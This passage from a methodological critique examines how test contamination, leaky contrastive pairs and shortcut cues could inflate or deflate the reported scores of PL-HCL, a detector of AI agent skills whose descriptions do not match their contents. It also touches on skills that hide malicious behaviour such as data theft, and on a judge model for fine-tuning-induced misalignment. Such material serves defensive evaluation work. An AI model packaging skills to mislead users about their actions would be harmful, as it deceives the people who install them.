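- The experiment measured only accuracy. Suppose that accuracy changes by 0.48 points, the largest average bias in the table, and that the whole change falls on misaligned items. Recall then changes by 2.4 points if 20% of the items are misaligned, and by 48 points if 1% are.
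- Each task involved classifying a single text. Dubey left out tasks that compare two texts, so the experiment could not show whether reading a mismatched pair makes the mismatch harder to detect.
- BERT and GPT-2 read at most 256 tokens of each text, while PL-HCL's views can be up to 40 times as long. A long package has more unusual names and addresses for a model to memorise.
- The labelled training that followed used at most 100 texts. PL-HCL's contrastive stage uses 476,301 examples.

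Gains from pretraining on independent text can also be misleading. Dubey points out that if a model improves only on texts from the benchmark's own distribution, its higher score doesn't show that it will do better on real tasks. A detector pretrained on some SkillsMP packages and tested on others could score higher for this reason without having read any of the test items.

### A leak that returns after fine-tuning

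A check immediately after pretraining may not reveal that a model has read test answers as well as questions. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) took four public models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters and trained two versions of each on another 25 billion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. They kept the data clean for one version and, for the other, inserted five copies of the test items from GSM8K (school maths problems) and MBPP (short Python tasks) into the first 2 billion tokens.

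The contaminated models' scores jumped when the test items appeared in training, then fell back as training continued. By the end of the 25 billion tokens, these models scored about the same as the clean ones.

The researchers then fine-tuned both versions on the benchmarks' separate training sets, which contained no test items. They used either supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked solutions, or GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards correct answers. The gap returned, with the contaminated models scoring more than 2 points higher in all but one reported comparison and up to 4 points higher for the smallest model.

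Since the fine-tuning data were clean, the advantage must come from the earlier exposure. Continued pretraining probably left the memorised solutions in the models but made the models less likely to use them, and fine-tuning on the same kind of problem reversed that effect. If the researchers had tested only after continued pretraining, they would have concluded that the contamination no longer mattered.

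To check whether the contaminated models had also become more capable, Kocyigit and Yildirim tested both versions on similar benchmarks that were not in the training data. After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models had almost no advantage on these benchmarks, so their higher scores on the leaked tests were inflated. After GRPO, they had a small advantage on the new benchmarks as well, which suggests they had learned something useful from the leaked items.

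The gap measured for any one model is imprecise. The researchers calculated 95% intervals as if the two versions' scores were independent. For the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, this gives a margin of about 3.8 points at 50% accuracy, so a gap of 2 or 3 points in one model could be chance. A paired comparison would probably give a smaller margin, because both versions answered the same problems, but the intervals also leave out variation between training runs. The combined evidence is stronger, because nearly every comparison showed the gap.

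There is less reason to expect a delayed effect from unlabelled text, because the model has no answer to recover. Dubey tested BERT and GPT-2 after fine-tuning, which would have revealed such an effect on those tasks. But no published experiment combines exposure to unlabelled text with a long contrastive stage.

### Repetition, model size and forgetting

A few copies of a labelled item usually have little lasting effect during pretraining, but a hundred or more can have a large effect. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens and scattered benchmark questions with their correct answers through the data. Four repetitions raised the score on those questions by about one point, and 144 repetitions raised it by 19.

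The model forgot much of its early training data, and later data had more influence. In a separate test, Bordt and Pawelczyk added faint random noise to some training texts as a watermark and checked whether they could detect it in the finished model. Watermarks added late in training were easier to detect.

Models need more repetition to reproduce longer answers. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on data containing up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems that require written solutions. Up to ten copies barely raised accuracy, but about 100 copies brought it close to the maximum. That is very heavy contamination, about 2% of the largest model's training tokens and a fifth of the smallest model's. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers,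 the advantage disappeared.

The benchmark questions in Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiment are probably a better guide for detectors than MATH, because their answers are short and a misalignment label is a single word.

Loss is much more sensitive to leakage than accuracy. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, including a single copy of the test set in the training data gave most models a lower loss on the test solutions than the fitted curve predicted for unlimited training on clean data. The exact comparison relies on extrapolating from five small models, but the experiment shows that a model can retain traces of a text long before its answers improve.

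The effect of model size depends on the training that follows. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, larger models gained more from contamination with the same number of copies, but additional fresh text also weakened that gain more readily. In Kocyigit and Yildirim's, the part of the maths gap that did not carry over to new problems grew with model size after supervised fine-tuning but shrank with model size after GRPO. Neither study tested models as large as PL-HCL's 8 billion parameters.

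Fine-tuning does not always bring back the effect of a leak in the way Kocyigit and Yildirim describe. Schaeffer and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on the clean training set lowered test loss when a model had been trained on fewer than ten copies of the test set, but raised it when the model had been trained on more. They attribute the rise to the model forgetting memorised solutions during fine-tuning. The two findings are compatible, since the five copies Kocyigit and Yildirim used fall in the range where fine-tuning lowered test loss. But fine-tuning also lowered the test loss of models trained on no copies, so this part of the MATH experiment does not show whether it widens the gap between clean and contaminated models.

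If each round of continued pretraining in PL-HCL makes a single pass over the data, a leaked challenge skill would probably appear only once or twice, in the short view and perhaps the full one. So few exposures make a small effect more likely. But the model would also have little time to forget the skill, because the two rounds together contain at most 192 million tokens, less than 1% of the 25 billion that Kocyigit and Yildirim used, and the contrastive stage follows immediately.

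### Test items in public base models

Developers who keep their own corpus clean can still start from a contaminated model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four public base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after the answer. It counted how many other test items each model wrote out in full, including the reference answer, and recalculated each model's average score over 20 benchmarks with all of those items marked wrong.

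| Base model | HumanEval reproduced | OpenBookQA reproduced | GSM8K reproduced | Average score | Average, reproduced items marked wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0% | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0% | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

In one case, ERNIE-5.5-Flash wrote out the next four problems from the HumanEval programming set in order, with their reference solutions and a typo from the original. Models can sometimes produce a text verbatim without having been trained on an exact copy. Bordt and Pawelczyk's model completed 74.4% of the sequences in one test verbatim, although it had never been trained on those exact sequences. But four consecutive problems with their solutions are hard to explain unless ERNIE-5.5-Flash was trained on the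 test file or a close copy of it.

The recalculated averages do not estimate the models' true ability, because a model may be able to solve an item it has also memorised. On OpenBookQA, ERNIE-5.5-Flash answered 98.6% of all questions correctly, and the published scores imply about 97% on the questions it did not reproduce. On GSM8K, they imply about 92% on the reproduced problems and 86% on the others. The inflation could therefore be much smaller than the 16.6-point fall in the average. It could also be larger than these comparisons suggest, since the model may have been trained on the remaining items without reproducing them.

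PL-HCL uses none of these four models. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models that went through both stages, is also unlikely to have had the challenge skills in its original pretraining data. Meta released it in 2024, before Anthropic introduced Agent Skills and well before Zhang and colleagues collected their corpus. At most, the data could have included older scripts and documentation that developers later copied into skills.

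Newer base models will not have this protection. Zhang and colleagues have published their dataset, and only the 60 malicious, misaligned skills in the challenge set require a data-use agreement. The training data of a model trained after the release may include much of the rest, with the labels. Anyone who tests such a model should also test it on newly collected skills and check whether its advantage over older models is similar on both sets.

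### What PL-HCL's results can rule out

After continued pretraining alone, PL-HCL's two models still had a misaligned-class F1 of at most 0.150. If the corpus contained copies of challenge skills, training on them did not make the models useful detectors.

The low F1 does not rule out a delayed benefit from exposure to test items. Kocyigit and Yildirim's contaminated models also showed no sign of contamination before fine-tuning. Most of PL-HCL's gain in the contrastive stage probably comes from learning to compare descriptions with contents, but a few points could come from exposure, and the published results don't show how much each contributed.

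F1 at a fixed threshold is also a blunt instrument for finding exposure. One could instead compare how much continued pretraining lowers the next-token loss on the challenge skills $C$ and on packages $U$ that the model has certainly not read:

$$D=\left[L_{\text{before}}(C)-L_{\text{after}}(C)\right]-\left[L_{\text{before}}(U)-L_{\text{after}}(U)\right].$$

Foundation-Sec-8B's loss on held-out skill text fell from 1.188 to 1.164, a drop of 0.024. If its loss on the challenge skills had fallen by 0.100, $D$ would be 0.076, which would suggest that the corpus contained those skills or close copies of them. The packages in $U$ should resemble the challenge skills in length and type, because continued pretraining lowers the loss more on some kinds of text than on others.

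A positive $D$ would show that the model was exposed to the test items, but not that its score was inflated. Dubey applied a published contamination test to Mistral 7B after pretraining on news texts. The test correctly identified exposure, with a p-value of 0.015 when the model was pretrained on the unlabelled test texts and 0.33 when it was pretrained on independent ones. However, the model's accuracy on that task had no detectable bias.

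### An experiment with and without the challenge skills

Only retraining can measure how much exposure changes PL-HCL's final score. The basic comparison is between two models that differ only in whether they read the unlabelled challenge skills during continued pretraining. Putting all the challenge skills in one run and none in the other would require replacement packages of the same kind, which are hard to find because the challenge set is not a random sample of the marketplace. Splitting the challenge set avoids this problem:

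1. Remove all relatives of the challenge skills from the training corpus. Divide the challenge set at random into halves A and B, with each structural family in one half and the same share of misaligned skills in both.
2. Train two copies of the same base model on this corpus. Add the text of half A to the continued pretraining of one copy and the text of half B to that of the other, without labels.
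3. Give both copies the same contrastive training, in the same order, with no challenge skill as an anchor or donor of metadata.
4. Test both copies on the whole challenge set after continued pretraining and again after each contrastive round. Use the same prompts and threshold for both, and take the labelled examples in the prompts from elsewhere.

Each skill then receives one label from a model that has read it and one from a model that has not. Let $d_i$ be 1 if the model flags misaligned skill $i$ and 0 if it does not. The effect of exposure on recall is

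$$\Delta=\frac{1}{294}\sum_{i=1}^{294}\left(d_i^{\text{read}}-d_i^{\text{unread}}\right).$$

Both models read half of the challenge set, so any general benefit from reading this kind of text largely cancels out. Dubey's comparison of test text with independent text uses the same logic.

If $\Delta$ is near zero after continued pretraining but positive after the contrastive stage, exposure has a delayed benefit. A negative $\Delta$ would mean that training on a mismatched package makes its mismatch harder to detect. The evaluators should make the same comparison for false positives and for the difference between the logits of the two labels. PL-HCL already flags no aligned skills, so exposure could make its answers on them more confident without changing any labels.

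One pair of runs would not be enough. If the two models disagree on 10% of the misaligned skills for random reasons, the 95% margin of error for $\Delta$ is about 3.6 points. An 80% chance of detecting a 2-point effect would require about seven pairs, assuming the random disagreements are independent from pair to pair. Zhang and colleagues needed about 48 hours on an H200, a data-centre GPU, to put one model through both stages, so seven pairs (14 models) would take about 670 hours.

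A single run can be misleading. In Dubey's data, analyses that used one random sample per task instead of 20 found a significant bias in one direction or the other 47% of the time, although the full data showed none.

The same design could measure labelled exposure by adding a line with the correct verdict to each package in step 2. Varying the number of copies from one to five would then show whether an 8-billion-parameter detector responds to repetition like the smaller models in the published experiments.

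## How contrastive pairs can leak or teach a shortcut

PL-HCL gets most of its gain from contrastive training, the only stage in which each package comes with something close to a label. Test packages that leak into this stage can therefore distort the test results more than those that leak into continued pretraining. The mismatched versions of packages can also carry traces of how the researchers made them, and a detector may learn to spot those traces instead of comparing a claim with its evidence.

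### One skill in three versions

Take a small skill for cleaning tables. Its description is "Removes duplicate rows from a CSV file", its instructions tell the agent to run a script, and its only resource is that script, dedupe.py. A version's score $a$ is again the average of the three cosine similarities between its layers, whose vectors $z_M$, $z_I$ and $z_R$ have length 1. The contrastive loss compares the three versions through each one's share $p$:

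$$p(X)=\frac{e^{a(X)/\tau}}{e^{a(P)/\tau}+e^{a(N^A)/\tau}+e^{a(N^B)/\tau}},\qquad \text{loss}=-\log p(P),\qquad \tau=0.07.$$

The table works this out with invented similarities. The instructions and the script are the same in every row.

| Version | Description | $M$–$I$ | $M$–$R$ | $I$–$R$ | Score $a$ | Share $p$ |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Matched, $P$ | Removes duplicate rows from a CSV file | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.595 |
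| Swapped, $N^A$ | Converts recipe quantities from cups to grams | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.017 |
| Corrupted, $N^B$ | Removes duplicate rows from a CSV file and corrects misspelt names | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.388 |

The loss is $-\log 0.595$, or 0.52. A gradient step pushes the matched score up in proportion to $1-p(P)$ and each mismatched score down in proportion to its own probability. Here 96% of the downward push falls on the corrupted version, because the model already gives the swapped version a low score. As the model gets better at rejecting swapped versions, training depends increasingly on the corrupted ones.

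Zhang and colleagues corrupt a description by rewriting a behaviour (as in the table), splicing in a phrase from another package's description, or replacing a real identifier with an invented one (for example, dedupe.py becomes rowpurge.py).

The description alone can separate the three versions, whereas the instructions and resources alone cannot. Suppose the vectors of all instructions share a component $c$, so that $z_I=\beta c+\dots$ for every package. The similarity $\cos(z_M,z_I)$ then includes the term $\beta\,(z_M\cdot c)$, which does not depend on the content of a particular package's instructions. Training can reduce the loss by making that term large for descriptions that developers wrote and small for descriptions that researchers altered, without the model comparing the description with the instructions.

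Swapping descriptions between packages offers some protection against this. Each swapped description is genuine text that also appears as a match in its own package, so a detector can't infer the label from the wording alone. Altered descriptions lack this protection because they appear only as mismatches.

### Pairs with familiar members

A pair can also leak when its two halves appeared separately in training. If the detector was trained on both the CSV skill and the recipe skill, the recipe description attached to the CSV script is a new combination, but the detector has already learned which description goes with each script.

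Park and Marcotte (2012), in *A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions*, studied this problem in programs that predict whether two proteins interact. They sorted test pairs into three classes by whether both, one or neither of the proteins appeared in the training data. When they split yeast and human data at random, both proteins appeared in the training data for over 99% of test pairs, but for only 19.2% of all possible human protein pairs. The seven methods they tested performed significantly differently on the three classes.

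*Predicting protein-protein interactions via multivariate mutual information of protein sequences* reports the size of the drop for a later method, a random forest that used features of both sequences, on the same yeast and human data:

| Test pairs | AUROC, yeast | AUROC, human | Share of possible human pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random split | 0.82 | 0.82 | |
| Both proteins in training | 0.82 | 0.82 | 19.2% |
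| One protein in training | 0.62 | 0.60 | 49.2% |
| Neither protein in training | 0.61 | 0.57 | 31.6% |

The random split gives the same result as the easiest class, and almost the whole drop comes with the first unfamiliar protein. Weighting the human figures by the last column gives an AUROC of about 0.63 instead of 0.82. (This is rough, since AUROCs for separate groups don't average exactly.)

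Papers on predicting protein interactions from sequence with deep learning typically report accuracies of 95% to 99%. To find out what the models were learning, Bernett, Blumenthal and List (2024) retrained six deep-learning methods in *Cracking the black box of deep sequence-based protein–protein interaction prediction*. In one experiment, they rewired the interacting pairs in the training data so that each protein kept roughly the same number of partners, but the pairings were biologically meaningless. Some methods still reached accuracies of up to 97% on the unaltered test pairs.

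A program can often label protein pairs correctly without learning what makes proteins interact, because many proteins appear almost only in interacting pairs or almost only in non-interacting ones. In one human dataset, Bernett and colleagues found at least one such protein in 87% of the interacting test pairs and 86% of the others. A program that used this tendency to label those pairs correctly and guessed on the rest would be right 93.25% of the time, close to what most methods scored. When the researchers completely separated the training and test proteins and kept similar sequences apart, accuracy fell to about chance. *Deep learning models for unbiased sequence-based PPI prediction plateau at an accuracy of 0.65* reports that better protein representations have since raised accuracy, but only to 65%.

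These drops don't predict how large the drop would be for skills, because a description and a script often share words, which a detector can use even when both are new. The skills data does have close counterparts to the one-sided members, though. Every altered description is one-sided by construction, and some genuine ones may be too, because Zhang and colleagues kept a random quarter of the contrastive examples. If training used only the sampled versions and donors were drawn evenly, about 65% of the genuine descriptions in the short round appeared only in mismatched versions, 13% only in matched ones and 22% in both. The model made a single pass over the data, so it had little chance to memorise them. Sampling whole packages with all their versions would still have avoided the imbalance, with no downside.

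(The loss as written also needs a matched version for every anchor, while the sample kept only a quarter of them. Either the training code rebuilt the missing ones or it judged each version separately, and in the second case clues in the description alone would matter more.)

An evaluator should therefore report results by familiarity. A skill's description and its package's contents play different roles, so skills need four figures: one each for pairs in which both are familiar, only the description is, only the contents are, or neither is. Park and Marcotte recommend four for pairs of a protein and a drug for the same reason. For matching product listings, the WDC benchmark described in *BEACON* (2026) already supports this kind of reporting, with versions in which 0%, 50% or 100% of the test products are new.

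Many skills share a description with another record, so the most common mixed case in a real marketplace is probably a familiar description with new contents. One example is an impostor that copies a popular skill's description. Training on the original should make the impostor easier to detect. I would not count that as leakage if the popular skill was public before the impostor appeared, because a deployed detector would have the same advantage.

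### Why donors must come from the same split

Grouping related packages before building any pairs keeps training and test anchors separate, but a swap can still bring in text from a donor in another split. Zhang and colleagues drew both anchors and donors from a short-round pool of 96,762 training, 12,058 validation and 11,992 test packages. It is unclear whether they also kept donors within each split. If they did not, text would leak between training and test pairs in both directions.

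About 80% of the swapped versions in the internal test would carry a description from a training package. Matched versions would not, because their descriptions come from test packages, except where several packages share a description. A program that remembered the training descriptions and flagged every version containing one would therefore catch about 80% of the swaps without reading the instructions, and its only false alarms would come from shared descriptions. PL-HCL wouldn't necessarily learn that rule, but its test score would not show whether it had done so or had compared the descriptions with the instructions.

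In the other direction, about a tenth of the training swaps would use a description from a test package. There were 96,831 training swaps, or 0.8 per package in the pool, so the descriptions of about 55% of the test packages would have appeared in at least one swap. The model would have seen those descriptions only as mismatches in training, and might then reject them in the test even when they are paired with their own packages. This leak would lower the score. If it happened, it did little visible harm, since Llama-3.1-8B accepted practically all of the 2,966 matched versions in the short-round test.

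Drawing each donor from the same split as its anchor closes both routes. The spliced phrases should also come from that split, because they too are taken from other packages.

### Leakage that lowers the score

Leakage through anchors can also make a score too low, because PL-HCL treats every published package as matched.

Suppose that the challenge set contains a skill described as providing encryption that its script doesn't perform, and that a near-copy with another owner remains in the training data. When the near-copy is used as an anchor, each training step raises the similarity between the false description and the script, which is the opposite of what the detector should learn. If a corrupted version happens to remove the false claim, training would lower the similarity between the script and the more accurate description.

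A near-copy of an aligned challenge skill has the opposite effect, since training raises a similarity that should be high. Leaked anchors should therefore produce few false alarms and more misses. PL-HCL's results fit this pattern, with no false alarms and 91 misses in its best setting.

A conservative threshold produces the same pattern, and there is direct evidence that Foundation-Sec-8B had one before skill training, when it rarely flagged any skill, aligned or misaligned. If training only made that threshold somewhat less conservative, the model would end up about where PL-HCL did. Because the model rarely flagged aligned skills, it also had almost no errors left to correct on their near-copies, so any leak through anchors would show up in the labels mainly as missed misaligned skills.

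If a fifth of the misaligned challenge skills (59 of them) had near-copies among the anchors and the detector missed all 59, its recall on the other 235 would be 86%, compared with the reported 69% on the full set. This is only an illustration, because nobody has counted the near-copies.

Mislabelled anchors could lower recall even without any copies. Marketplaces contain naturally misaligned skills, and those in the training data are labelled as matched. If a tenth of the packages were misaligned, about 2,400 of the 24,315 matched examples in the short round would have the wrong label, and the model would learn to classify ordinary exaggeration as matched. This is label noise rather than leakage, so a better split wouldn't remove it.

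The three explanations make different predictions about the missed skills:

- If near-copies are to blame, misses should be concentrated among skills with relatives in the training data, and the model should find those skills unusually plausible.
- If mislabelled anchors are to blame, misses should be concentrated in common kinds of mismatch, whether or not a skill has relatives.
- If the threshold is to blame, most missed skills should fall just short of it and still look more suspicious than a typical aligned skill.

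If PL-HCL's AUROC and labels come from the same score, its low AUROC implies that the missed skills rank below most aligned ones, which is evidence that the threshold alone doesn't explain the misses. Either kind of mistaken training could have caused this ranking. To tell the two apart, evaluators could measure how far training moved the logits on each misaligned skill from the untrained model's logits, then compare skills that have relatives among the anchors with similar skills that have none. The untrained baseline matters because widely copied skills may be harder to judge regardless of training.

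### Recognising the alteration

A classifier can do well on some benchmarks without using the question. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) trained a logistic regression on six surface features of an answer, including its length, negations and hedging words, and kept the correct and incorrect answers to each question on the same side of the split. On HaluEval QA, a collection of accurate and hallucinated answers, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.973. The hallucinated answers averaged 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3.

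HaluBench has the same flaw because it takes 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA. The six features reach 0.971 on those examples. The flaw is weaker in other datasets, where Namjoo and colleagues report 0.821 for MedHallu (a medical benchmark), 0.715 for TruthfulQA (which tests for common misconceptions) and 0.509 for PIQA (a test of physical common sense). Length is not always the main clue. By itself it reaches only 0.710 on MedHallu, and on TruthfulQA the main clue is negation, which is partly legitimate because the right response to a misconception is often a denial.

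PL-HCL's corrupted descriptions could have similar flaws. A rewritten behaviour may be longer or smoother than what developers write, a spliced phrase may change the subject mid-sentence, and an invented file name may look unlike real ones. Zhang and colleagues did not publish an audit for these flaws, so it is not known whether the descriptions have them.

Detectors can rely on a familiar template even when the evidence that should decide the label is visible. The 90 same-template benign skills that SkillScreen flagged come from SkillFortifyBench, a source that Huang and colleagues held out of training. The template also has 90 malicious variants, which differ from the benign ones only in their commands, for example rm -rf, which deletes files, instead of df -h, which displays free disk space. In every training run, SkillScreen flagged all 180. It therefore caught every malicious skill,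 but its balanced accuracy across both halves is 0.5, the same as a program that flags everything.

GPT-5.5 flagged none of the benign variants, and Huang and colleagues say that it read the commands. That may be right, but it also missed more than half of the malicious skills from the held-out sources, so a general tendency not to flag skills could partly explain the result. Its results on the 90 malicious variants would settle this.

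A small judge built on Gemma-2-2B was meant to measure how misaligned another model had become, but it learned to detect fine-tuning in general. Its developer trained it on models that had learned varying amounts of bad medical advice, and early results were impressive. It later flagged a model fine-tuned on secure code as often as one fine-tuned on insecure code. Comparing misaligned models only with the original, untouched model had hidden the problem.

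### Checks for shortcuts

The Gemma judge failed when its developer compared it with a control that had gone through the same treatment with harmless content. The equivalent control for PL-HCL is a faithful rewrite. Researchers would pass the original description through the procedure that produces corrupted ones, but keep its meaning and label the result as matched. If the detector rejects faithful rewrites about as often as corrupted ones, it has learned to recognise rewriting. Adding faithful rewrites to the training data would also stop signs of rewriting from giving away the label, although someone would have to check that the rewrites kept the original meaning.

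Other checks look for different faults:

- A metadata-only baseline trains a classifier on descriptions without instructions or resources. Its AUROC should be close to 0.5 for evenly drawn swaps. A high AUROC for corrupted descriptions means that the internal test can be passed without any comparison.
- A surface-feature baseline does the same with a handful of counts, such as words, negations and file names. It is weaker, but it identifies the clue, which makes the flaw easier to fix.
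- An unseen type of negative tests whether the skill carries over. Researchers would train without spliced phrases, for instance, and then test on them. A detector that compares claims with evidence should lose little.
- A rewired training set adapts Bernett and colleagues' experiment. The supposedly matched versions get random genuine descriptions, and the corrupted versions stay as they are. A detector trained on this nonsense that still separates matched from corrupted versions in the proper test must be using the wording.

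A weak baseline can miss shortcuts that a stronger model can find. SNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another, and Namjoo and colleagues' six features reach an AUROC of only 0.591 on it. But earlier researchers had trained a text classifier on the second sentence alone, and it was right about 67% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three possible answers. The metadata-only baseline should therefore be a language model of roughly the detector's size.

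A high baseline shows that a clue is available, but not that the detector uses it. Near-identical pairs like those in SkillFortifyBench are a good way to find out whether it does. For PL-HCL, both versions of a skill could have a description that promises to display disk space, with a single command changed so that one version displays it and the other deletes files. The shared description then can't reveal the label. This would also be a new type of mismatch for PL-HCL, because its own negatives always change the description and leave the contents alone.

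If a baseline finds a clue, researchers can delete the examples that contribute most to it. Namjoo and colleagues cut TruthfulQA from 790 question pairs to 476 this way, which lowered the AUROC of their six features from 0.715 to 0.528. Deletion removes only the clues that someone thought to measure. PL-HCL has hundreds of thousands of artificial examples, enough to delete many, so I would try deletion first and turn to better rewriting if the metadata-only baseline's score stayed high.

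### Internal and final tests disagree

Zhang and colleagues tested the contrastive stage on held-out packages with the same kinds of artificial mismatch as in training. The table sets those results beside the challenge set. (The internal results carry the name of Foundation-Sec-8B's reasoning variant, and the comparison assumes that it is the same model.)

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Foundation-Sec-8B |
|---|---:|---:|
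| Matched versions accepted, short round / full round | 100.0% / 99.6% | 99.4% / 98.4% |
| Swapped versions rejected, short / full | 99.8% / 99.2% | 99.4% / 94.0% |
| Corrupted versions rejected, short / full | 98.9% / 96.4% | 59.7% / 60.2% |
| Misaligned challenge skills caught, of 294, with 0 / 2 / 5 examples | 101 / 191 / 187 | 133 / 203 / 201 |

Swaps are easy for both models, which isn't surprising because a random donor usually does something unrelated. The models differ sharply on the corrupted versions. Foundation-Sec-8B accepts about 40% of them, and in the short round about three in five of all the versions it accepts are mismatches. Its overall accuracy in that round is 83.0%, lower than the 88.3% it would score by always answering "mismatched".

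Foundation-Sec-8B catches more of the natural mismatches than Llama-3.1-8B with every prompt. Its lead of 12 skills when the prompt includes two examples is small enough to be chance, and two models are too few to establish that the internal test ranks detectors in reverse order. But Llama-3.1-8B's lead of more than 36 points on corrupted versions gave it no advantage on natural mismatches, and that needs explaining.

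A shortcut would explain it, since Llama-3.1-8B may have learned to spot altered text, which is useless on descriptions that nobody altered. But there are at least two explanations that don't involve a shortcut. Foundation-Sec-8B may rank corrupted versions below matched ones quite well but have its cut-off in the wrong place, in which case the AUROC for each kind of mismatch would be much higher than 60%. The two tests also measure different things, so a model could be good at one and mediocre at the other. The internal test uses similarities between layers, while the final test compares the logits of two answers to a question, so the contrastive training can affect the final answer only through the weights that both tasks share.

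The metadata-only baseline would help to choose between these explanations. If it rejected 95% of the corrupted versions, Llama-3.1-8B's 98.9% would be no evidence that the model was making a comparison. If it did no better than chance, the shortcut explanation would be hard to defend.

Zhang and colleagues have a good counterargument, which is that the detector catches natural mismatches after training only on artificial ones. A detector that recognised only traces of rewriting would flag natural misaligned skills no more often than aligned ones, since neither contains such traces. Those traces therefore cannot explain why Foundation-Sec-8B, even with no examples in the prompt, flagged 133 misaligned skills and no aligned ones.

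The argument is weaker if artificial and natural mismatches share a clue. Developers who exaggerate may write vaguer or grander descriptions than developers who don't, and a rewritten behaviour may sound grand too. A detector could learn to flag descriptions with that tone and do well on both tests without ever checking a claim against a script. Success on 203 skills also doesn't explain why the detector missed the other 91. It may compare claims with scripts in some cases and rely on wording in others.

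A further experiment could directly test, without retraining, whether the detector compares each description with the rest of the skill. Evaluators would swap the descriptions of the 1,150 aligned challenge skills within each marketplace category and run the detector again. This would take little compute, since the original evaluation took under two hours on an H200. A detector that reads only descriptions would still flag none of the skills, because it accepted all the same descriptions before. If the detector does compare them with the rest of the skill, it should flag nearly all of the skills. Swapped descriptions are cruder than most natural mismatches, so the evaluators could follow up by editing each description by hand to make one claim false, with an equally long but accurate edit as the control.

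## How a challenge set is collected and labelled

PL-HCL's internal test contains only mismatches the researchers created, so most of the evidence that the detector works comes from the challenge set. The value of that evidence depends on which skills are in the set and how people labelled them.

A random test split would have been easier to build, but it would have contained too few attacks to be of much use. Liu and colleagues confirmed malicious behaviour in 0.19% of the skills on SkillsMP, the marketplace PL-HCL's skills come from. At that rate, a random sample of 1,444 skills would include about three malicious ones, whereas the challenge set has 273. However, a challenge set doesn't show how a detector performs on ordinary uploads.

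### Held out and different are separate properties

A test item is held out if neither it nor any closely related item was used in training or model selection. It comes from a different distribution if the process that produced it differs from the one that produced the training data. A random tenth of a corpus, set aside before training, is held out but has the same distribution as the rest. If developers consult a collection of new jailbreaks while choosing a threshold, that collection is not held out, even though it comes from a different distribution.

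Feng and colleagues measured how much the difference in distribution matters in their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution). They trained guard models on 85,164 labelled conversations, then tested them on held-out conversations, including 784 unsafe ones of the same type and 10,235 with the seven excluded types of failure. At a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, a guard model with 9 billion parameters caught 90.8% of the familiar failures but an average of 31.3% across the seven unfamiliar sets. (The published average of 38.8% also counts the familiar set.) The model caught 82.7% of replies that tried to control the user and none of the insecure code.

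A challenge set also needs unfamiliar aligned items. Feng and colleagues combined the guard model with two measures of how unusual a conversation is: how poorly a language model predicts its text, and how far its activations lie from those of safe training conversations. Average recall on the seven sets rose to 39.2%, but the combined detector also flagged 97.8% of safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili. A test containing only unfamiliar failures would not have revealed these false positives. They may be easy to reduce, since adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference data for the activation measure cut the false-positive rate of a simpler combination from 98.4% to 7.6%.

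PL-HCL's challenge set differs from the training data mainly in that its mismatches occurred naturally. Its skills come from the same marketplace and were collected over the same three days, so it can't show a drop in performance on new sources like the one SkillScreen had.

### From scanner flags to two labels

Zhang and colleagues built the challenge set in three steps:

1. A program called the MASB scanner searched the collected packages and ranked its flags by severity.
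2. The researchers inspected the flagged skills in a sandbox, an isolated environment that recorded network connections, new processes, file writes, installed dependencies and possible data theft.
3. Human annotators compared each skill's metadata with what its instructions and resources do. They labelled the skill aligned or misaligned, and separately safe, suspicious or malicious.

| | Safe | Suspicious | Malicious | Total |
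|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Aligned | 685 | 252 | 213 | 1,150 |
| Misaligned | 196 | 38 | 60 | 294 |

With both labels, one can check whether a detector mistakes danger for misdescription. A perfect detector of malicious skills would have a recall of 20.4% and a false-positive rate of 18.5% when scored on the alignment labels, hardly better than guessing. PL-HCL flagged none of the 465 aligned skills labelled suspicious or malicious, so it must be detecting something other than danger.

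It is less clear how the annotators labelled a skill that does what its description promises but also steals passwords. Zhang and colleagues ask whether the rest of the package supports the metadata, and a package can fully support a description that leaves out the theft. But they also count skills that mask harmful behaviour as misaligned, which could include this one.

The annotators labelled only 22% of the malicious skills misaligned, which suggests that they often chose "aligned" in such cases. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that 115 of their 157 malicious skills (73%) had capabilities that a reader could not infer from the documentation. One actor's template might account for much of this, but even if all 85 of that actor's skills had hidden capabilities, 30 of the other 72 (42%) did too.

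The two groups may have studied different skills. Zhang and colleagues may have labelled openly offensive tools malicious, whereas Liu and colleagues aimed to exclude legitimate penetration-testing tools. If that doesn't explain the gap, some skills with hidden theft are labelled "aligned", and a useful warning about them would count as a false alarm. A written rule for labelling undeclared behaviour, with a few examples, would resolve the question.

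### What the scanner leaves out

In the procedure Zhang and colleagues describe, only skills that triggered the scanner were labelled. A scanner that looks for threats could easily miss a skill that promises to convert spreadsheets but contains only general advice about them, because it has no risky command. The scanner does find some harmless mismatches, since 196 of the misaligned skills are safe, but nobody knows how many it misses.

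Let $s$ be the share of all misaligned skills that the scanner flags, and let $r_1$ and $r_0$ be the detector's recall on flagged and unflagged ones. Its recall on all misaligned skills is then

$$r=s\,r_1+(1-s)\,r_0.$$

The challenge set measures only $r_1$, which is 0.69. If the scanner flags half of all misaligned skills, the detector's overall recall could be from 35% to 85%.

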